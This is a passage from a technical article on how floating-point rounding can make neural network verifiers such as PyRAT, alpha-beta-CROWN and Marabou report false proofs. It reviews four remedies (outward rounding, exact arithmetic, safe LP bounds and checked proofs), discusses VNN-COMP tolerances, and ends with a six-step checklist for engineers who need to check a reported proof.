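A tool can describe the deployed computation correctly and still return a wrong verdict because of its own rounding. Mistry and colleagues' encoding is exact, but the solver works in float64 and accepts any value within 10^−9 of an integer as an integer. This is harmless for 8-bit formats, but for 16-bit formats the encoding needs a c within about 9 × 10^−10 of 1. If v is exactly 13, the solver could then accept 12.0000000009 as the integer 12, and the shifted result would be one unit too low. Such an error adds behaviour the program doesn't have, so it is more likely to cause a false alarm than a false proof.

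Four remedies address rounding in the verifier. None of them accounts for rounding in the network.

**Outward rounding.** Support for outward rounding, described in the first section, can depend on the hardware. The analyser PyRAT guarantees it only on a CPU, because its GPU version relies on PyTorch, which can't control the rounding direction.

Tsao and Talbot, in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (2026), compared such tools on nine cases from VNN-COMP 2025, with a limit of five minutes each. They switched off the initial searches for counterexamples to test the proof methods alone. Two small networks had real violations, which other tools found. PyRAT's GPU version wrongly reported both properties as proved. α,β-CROWN made the same mistake for both on a CPU and for one on a GPU. PyRAT's CPU version made no mistakes but finished only one case.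 JET, Tsao and Talbot's own solver, rounds outward on both kinds of hardware. It found both violations and timed out on the other seven cases.

In the competition itself, α,β-CROWN had answered every case in this benchmark correctly, evidently because its counterexample search found the violations before the proof method could miss them. The networks may also be unusually sensitive to rounding. Manino and colleagues describe a construction with the same name as the benchmark, in which every counterexample reaches the limit exactly. If the competition used it, a tiny error would be enough to lose the counterexample. Tsao and Talbot attribute the wrong answers to rounding but don't trace them to a particular operation.

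**Exact rational arithmetic.** *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (Tobler, Syeda and Murray, 2025) introduced the exact certifier that Murray later attacked. It stores every number as a fraction, so it rounds only where it is programmed to, and it bounds the resulting error. Bounding the spectral norms is slow, taking tens of hours for the first layer of the CIFAR-10 network.

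Both certifiers use Gram iteration for this step. A matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, is never smaller than its spectral norm. Replacing W by WᵀW squares the spectral norm, so the verifier can repeat this replacement, take the Frobenius norm of the result, and undo the squaring with square roots to get an upper bound. For the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose spectral norm is 1.414, the bounds after zero, one, two and three replacements are 2, 1.68, 1.54 and 1.48.

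Murray runs the matrix products in float64, bounds their rounding errors, and adds those bounds to the result. The CIFAR-10 calculation for all layers then takes 19.5 seconds, and on the three image models the results agree with the exact ones to about ten digits. The simpler Frobenius bound is 4 to 16 times too large for each hidden layer, and these factors multiply across the layers, so the certifier would prove nothing if it used that bound.

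**Safe bounds for linear programs.** Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004) showed how to get a rigorous bound from a solver that rounds. Along with its answer, a linear-programming solver returns multipliers for combining the constraints into a bound. A short calculation with outward rounding can correct for errors in these multipliers.

In the running example on [0.75, 1], the two sigmoid values s₁ and s₂ satisfy s₁ ≤ 0.63123 + 0.25226x and s₂ ≥ 0.52354 + 0.20752x. The correct multipliers, 1 and 1, give y ≤ 0.1524. If the solver returns 0.999 and 1.001 instead, the combined constraints bound 0.999s₁ − 1.001s₂, which differs from y by 0.001s₁ + 0.001s₂. Since both sigmoid values are at most 1, adding 0.002 covers the difference. This gives y ≤ 0.1529, a slightly looser but valid bound. The method needs known limits on every variable, and sigmoid outputs always have them.

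**Independently checked proofs.** Marabou can record a proof for a second, simpler program to check. For a ReLU network, the proof contains the case distinctions Marabou made and, for each case, multipliers that combine the constraints into a contradiction such as 0 ≥ 1. Finding the multipliers takes a long search, but checking them takes only multiplication and addition, so the checker can use exact arithmetic. An error in Marabou's search then leads to a rejected proof instead of a false guarantee. A "proved" result from Marabou has this protection only if someone records the proof and runs the checker on it. This style of proof doesn't directly cover sigmoids.

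### Competition results and tolerances

VNN-COMP results are the most convenient comparison of verifiers, but they depend on the tolerances described earlier. For 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* also lists the results without a tolerance, case by case, in an appendix under "Zero Tolerance". These are a better guide to soundness than the results with a tolerance.

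The 2026 tolerance of 10^−4 on outputs is harmless for the running example with a limit of 0.16, because the margin is about 100 times the tolerance. With the tighter limit of 0.14973852, the margin is 2 × 10^−8, so an input that satisfies the property could earn points as a counterexample. A competition result also covers only one configuration of a tool, as the α,β-CROWN case shows. The competition tests properties of the real-arithmetic network, so a perfect score is not evidence that a tool handles rounding in the deployed network.

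### Checking a reported proof

Whichever tool produced the verdict, an engineer can check it in six steps:

1. **Identify the computation.** Compare the weights in the verified file with the deployed weights, bit by bit. Record the number format that the tool assumed and the mode in which it ran, since the CPU and GPU versions may give different guarantees.
2. **Replay every counterexample in the deployed code.** If the output doesn't violate the property there, the counterexample may be spurious or may hold only in real arithmetic.
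3. **Search for violations of a reported proof.** Run the deployed code near the input where the verified bound comes closest to the limit, as in the earlier tests for false guarantees.
4. **Compare the margin with the error bound.** Subtract the tool's proven bound from the limit. The result must be at least as large as the bound on the deviation over the whole region. If the tool already includes rounding, check which operations it covers.
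5. **Check the assumptions against the deployment.** These include the summation order, fused operations, overflow, subnormals, the format of stored values, and the accuracy of the exponential.
6. **Give the tool a false property.** Use the same settings as for the real proof, but switch off any initial search for counterexamples. If the tool declares the false property proved, its other proofs need independent checking.

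Manino and colleagues' work shows why the second step is worthwhile. When they translated VNN-COMP networks into C, they replayed the counterexamples for 208 properties that the competition had listed as violated. For two of these properties, none of the recorded counterexamples worked in the C program, so they removed both. They had no equivalent test for the properties listed as true and had to trust the real-arithmetic verifiers.

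For the running example, suppose a supplier reports that the four-piece linear proof gives y ≤ 0.1524 and that the network runs in float32. The proven bound is 0.0076 below the limit. With the usual three-step sigmoid and an accurate exponential, the deviation is at most about 2.5 × 10^−7, which is 30,000 times smaller than that margin, so the fourth step succeeds. For the sixth step, the engineer can have the same tool try to prove y ≤ 0.1497, which is false at x = 1.

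The fifth step could still reverse the decision. If the program calculates in float32 but stores the two sigmoid values in E4M3, the property fails, as the first section showed.
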